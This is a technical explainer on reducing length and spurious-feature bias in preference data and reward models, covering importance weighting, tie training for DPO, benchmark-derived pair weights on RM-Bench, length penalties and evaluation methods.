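Weights can lose their influence if training goes on long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks with class weight ratios as extreme as 256 to 1. The weights had a significant effect early on, but for most ratios the results eventually became indistinguishable from those of unweighted training.

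The logistic loss shows why. When a margin m is large, a pair's loss is about e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 therefore acts like a handicap of ln 256, or about 5.5 points. If the network can classify every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing all the margins, so a fixed handicap matters less and less. L2 regularization limits this growth by penalizing large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

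Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain mathematically why the effect of weights fades as training continues in models that can separate their training data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that with a finite number of training steps, weights can still affect how well a model generalizes, through the margins and through the balance between training and target data.

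The fading of the weights' effect is probably a minor concern in a single pass over preference data. The model sees each pair once, and accuracies of 60% to 80% on new pairs suggest that it can't rank them all correctly. Repeated passes make fading more likely, as does weighted sampling, which can show the model the same rare pair ten times in one run. A developer who trains for several passes should compare the weighted and unweighted models at each checkpoint.

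### A theory of spurious features

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) works out when DPO learns to rely on a feature that should not matter. It assumes that a response's score is a weighted sum of causal features, which determine how good the response is, and spurious features, such as length at equal content, which only correlate with the verdict.

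With one feature of each kind, let c and s be the chosen-minus-rejected differences in the causal and the spurious feature. If margins are small, their equations give a learned spurious weight of

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s] - \mathbb{E}[cs]\,\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s^2] - \mathbb{E}[cs]^2}$$

The E[s] term reflects an average difference in the spurious feature, such as chosen responses being longer. The E[cs] term appears when the two features vary together, which Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage. They conclude that either term is generally enough to produce a nonzero spurious weight, and that more data from the same source won't remove that weight.

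Balancing makes E[s] zero but does not remove the leakage term. If responses with more information are also longer, E[cs] is positive, so θ_s becomes negative and the model learns to penalize length, as the ideal reward model did above.

An important exception is that the two terms cancel when annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model based only on the causal feature and the model being trained can measure that feature. Training on the original pairs then gives length no weight, even if chosen responses are much longer on average. Balancing those pairs would introduce a bias.

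### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the data instead. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and the developer picks the winner at random. Averaged over both possible labels, its loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest when the score difference m is 0, so the model learns to give the two responses equal scores. To correct for length, a tied pair might consist of a clear answer and a padded version of it. Ties have an advantage over balancing because they teach the model to give padding no credit, without reducing the credit for information that makes a response longer.

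The theory also estimates how many ties a developer needs. If ordinary pairs make up a share α of the data, and spurious differences have an average square of λ₀ in ordinary pairs and σ² in ties (the same for every spurious feature), the spurious weights shrink to at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of their original size. With 25% ties and σ² five times λ₀, the bound is 37.5%.

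The language-model experiment used artificial hotel choices. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as building age and lobby size merely correlated with quality in training. Ordinary DPO picked the better hotel 92% of the time on data similar to the training data, but only 64% of the time when the correlations were reversed. Adding ties raised accuracy on the reversed data to 87% and left accuracy on the similar data unchanged.

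This is a large improvement, but changing an answer's length without affecting its content is harder than changing a hotel's lobby size. Length ties therefore pose the same difficulty as the rewritten responses discussed earlier. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, a reader asked what happens if developers can judge quality only imperfectly. According to the reply, tie training can't go beyond the best available judgment, but it can still reduce reliance on cruder signs of quality.

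*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) chooses the ties on which an ordinary DPO model has the largest margin in either direction, because a tie does nothing if the model already scores both responses equally. With 500 selected ties, accuracy under reversed correlations reached 92.1% on a hotel task, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a task where the safer response usually had more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The researchers made the emoji ties by deleting every emoji from the winning response, but there is no equally clean way to change a response's length.

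### Weights based on effects on a benchmark

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) also weights preference pairs, but derives the weights from each pair's estimated effect on a benchmark, RM-Bench. RM-Bench presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, and the incorrect answer does on the Hard split. On the Normal split, both answers have the same style. A reward model that relies on length or formatting therefore does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

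The method has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the preference pairs.
2. Create many slightly different versions of it by continuing training with random noise while keeping the parameters close to where they started.
3. For every version, record the loss on each training pair and on each RM-Bench split.
4. Calculate how each split's loss varies with each pair's loss. If they rise and fall together, giving that pair more weight should reduce the loss on that split.
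5. Choose a desired change in the split losses, solve for the pair weights that should produce it, and train a new reward model with those weights.

The quantity in step 4 is called a susceptibility. For split i and training pair j, it is

$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

where φᵢ is the loss on the split, ℓⱼ the loss on the pair and L the average training loss. The covariance runs over the noisy versions of the model. The weights are then

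$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{+} d\mu)_j$$

Here dμ lists the desired changes, α sets the strength, and χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which gives the smallest adjustment to the weights that should produce those changes. The calculation assumes that responses to small changes in weight are linear. Wang and colleagues use much larger changes and rely on experiments to show that the direction of the adjustment is still useful.

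They used the method to train Gemma 2 9B for one pass on 74,508 pairs from the public Skywork dataset. The main target was higher loss on Easy and lower loss on Normal and Hard. About 5.3% of the weights were negative, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs and used the weights' absolute values. A finer target had separate goals for five types of prompt, such as chat and code. The table shows average accuracy in percent over five training runs, including accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test set.

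| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Main target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Finer target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

The main target raised accuracy on Hard by 14.2 points but lowered it by 14.0 on Easy and 1.5 on Normal. The model became much less dependent on style but no better at recognizing a correct answer when both answers had the same style. That is a reasonable outcome for a method meant to remove a bias, but it also shows that a result on Hard means little without the results on Easy and Normal.

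With the main target, accuracy on the Easy version of one type of RM-Bench prompt fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. These prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, so a full answer is correct and a refusal is wrong. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a refusal less than half as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27% of them had a negative weight. Setting all 2,112 weights to 1 brought accuracy back to 83.0% without reducing the gain on Hard. Anyone who weights pairs by length can similarly check which kinds of pairs lost the most weight.

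The finer target avoided most of this damage but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. The researchers had used that test set to choose their settings, so it isn't a fully independent check. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, but developers can reuse the weights on related models. The main target's weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

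### The length-only baseline

The weights from the main target correlated with the length gap in words at −0.228, so the gap accounts for only about 5% of their variation. To test whether length alone could produce the same benefit, Wang and colleagues trained a model with weights that depended only on the length gap. Each row below comes from a single training run, so the numbers differ slightly from the averages above.

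| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Main target | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length-only weights raised accuracy on Hard by 30 points, more than twice as much as the main target did. But they lowered accuracy by 41 points on Easy and 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. The model now did better when the incorrect answer was more elaborate, so its original bias had reversed.

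These were not inverse-probability weights. They were a linear function of the length gap, scaled to match the weights from the main target. If z is the chosen-minus-rejected gap measured in standard deviations from its average, the published values give

$$\rho = 0.966 - 2.47\,z \qquad \text{for } -1 \le z \le 1$$

and all other pairs had a weight of 1. At z = 1 the weight is −1.50, and at z = −1 it is 3.44. Every pair with z between 0.39 and 1 has a negative weight. If the researchers handled these as they did the others, they trained on many pairs with the longer, chosen response relabeled as the loser. It is hardly surprising that the bias reversed.

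Inverse-probability weights are never negative, and they are much less extreme when the imbalance is mild. If the longer response wins 60% of pairs at a given length gap, the pairs it wins get a weight of 1.67 and the pairs it loses get 2.5. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well propensity weighting would work. Wang and colleagues say that a weaker version of the length-only weights might have given a better trade-off.

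### Correcting the score instead of the data

The simplest correction subtracts a constant times the response's length from its score. Singhal and colleagues tried such a penalty during reinforcement learning. On two of their three datasets, training failed to increase the reward. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72 but won only 44% of comparisons with answers from the model trained without the penalty. This penalty, like the length term in Zhang and colleagues' loss, assumes that each additional token has the same effect on the score, whether a response has 50 tokens or 1,000.

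Zhao and colleagues drop that assumption. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from response length alone. The network can learn any smooth curve. They then continue training the reward model with the loss

$$L_{\text{debiased}} = \big|\mathrm{corr}(r, \hat r)\big| + L_{BT}$$

where r is the reward model's score, r̂ is the network's prediction and L_BT is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The first term penalizes any correlation between the scores and the fitted length curve. The two models take turns training, eight steps at a time, so the small network can pick up whatever length pattern remains.

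On pairs from HH-RLHF, this lowered accuracy where the chosen response was longer, raised it where the chosen response was shorter, and lowered it slightly overall. Zhao and colleagues also report higher length-controlled win rates and less verbose answers when they used the corrected reward model to relabel pairs for DPO or to pick the best of eight responses.

The small network takes a response's length as input but not its prompt, so the method assumes one length curve for all prompts. It could therefore apply the same correction to a long history of a town and a long refusal. The penalty also removes correlation with length even when that correlation comes from useful information. Zhao and colleagues mention another method, ALBM, that adjusts the correction to the prompt.

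According to Zhao and colleagues, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates how much of a trained reward model's score is due to length by fitting a straight line to the scores of responses of similar length. Because each line covers only a small range of lengths, the overall relation between length and score can be curved. This takes much less computation than retraining, but it too cannot show whether longer responses score higher because they are longer or because they are better.

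Developers can also edit a reward model's activations. *One Bias After Another* uses probes to find directions associated with length and then removes those directions. It tests the method on math problems, because a solution can be short or long and still be correct. The paper reports that the correction keeps the reward model from preferring an incorrect solution just because it is longer, without reducing ordinary accuracy. Preventing this error is a narrower goal than making scores independent of length, and a more sensible one, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

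### Testing the trained model

Comparing accuracy on pairs with a longer and a shorter chosen response, as before, also works for a corrected model, but equal accuracy isn't always the right goal. Suppose a reward model always recognizes the better response. Its accuracy in the two groups still depends on the annotators:

| Annotators | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter |
|---|---|---|
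| Favor length | 69% | 86% |
| Ignore length | 95% | 79% |

In the first row, the better response is longer in half the pairs, and annotators pick it 90% of the time when it is longer but only 60% when it is shorter. In the second row, the better response is longer in 70% of pairs, and annotators pick it 90% of the time regardless of length. A perfect judge of quality would look biased toward short responses in the first row and toward long ones in the second. Tests with independently verified answers, such as the math and code problems in RM-Bench, avoid this problem.

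Researchers should calculate the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt, because some prompts call for longer answers than others. That correlation should be zero only if quality is unrelated to length among those responses. To check, they could ask people to rate a few hundred of the responses while ignoring length, then compare the correlation between rating and length with the one between score and length.

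Output length after DPO or reinforcement learning shows whether a bias in the scores affects what the language model writes. Shorter answers are not necessarily better, so the developer should also have people or judge models compare answers of similar length. Including the model from before preference training as a reference helps too. On Stack Exchange, the balanced reward model led to shorter answers than the language model gave before this training, which a comparison with standard reinforcement learning alone would not have shown.

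The developer also needs to test the corrected model on data from a different source, where length and quality are related differently. Using two tests, one where the better response is longer and one where it is shorter, can reveal both the original bias and an overcorrection. The developer should set aside at least one such dataset until every choice about weights, penalties and training time is final.
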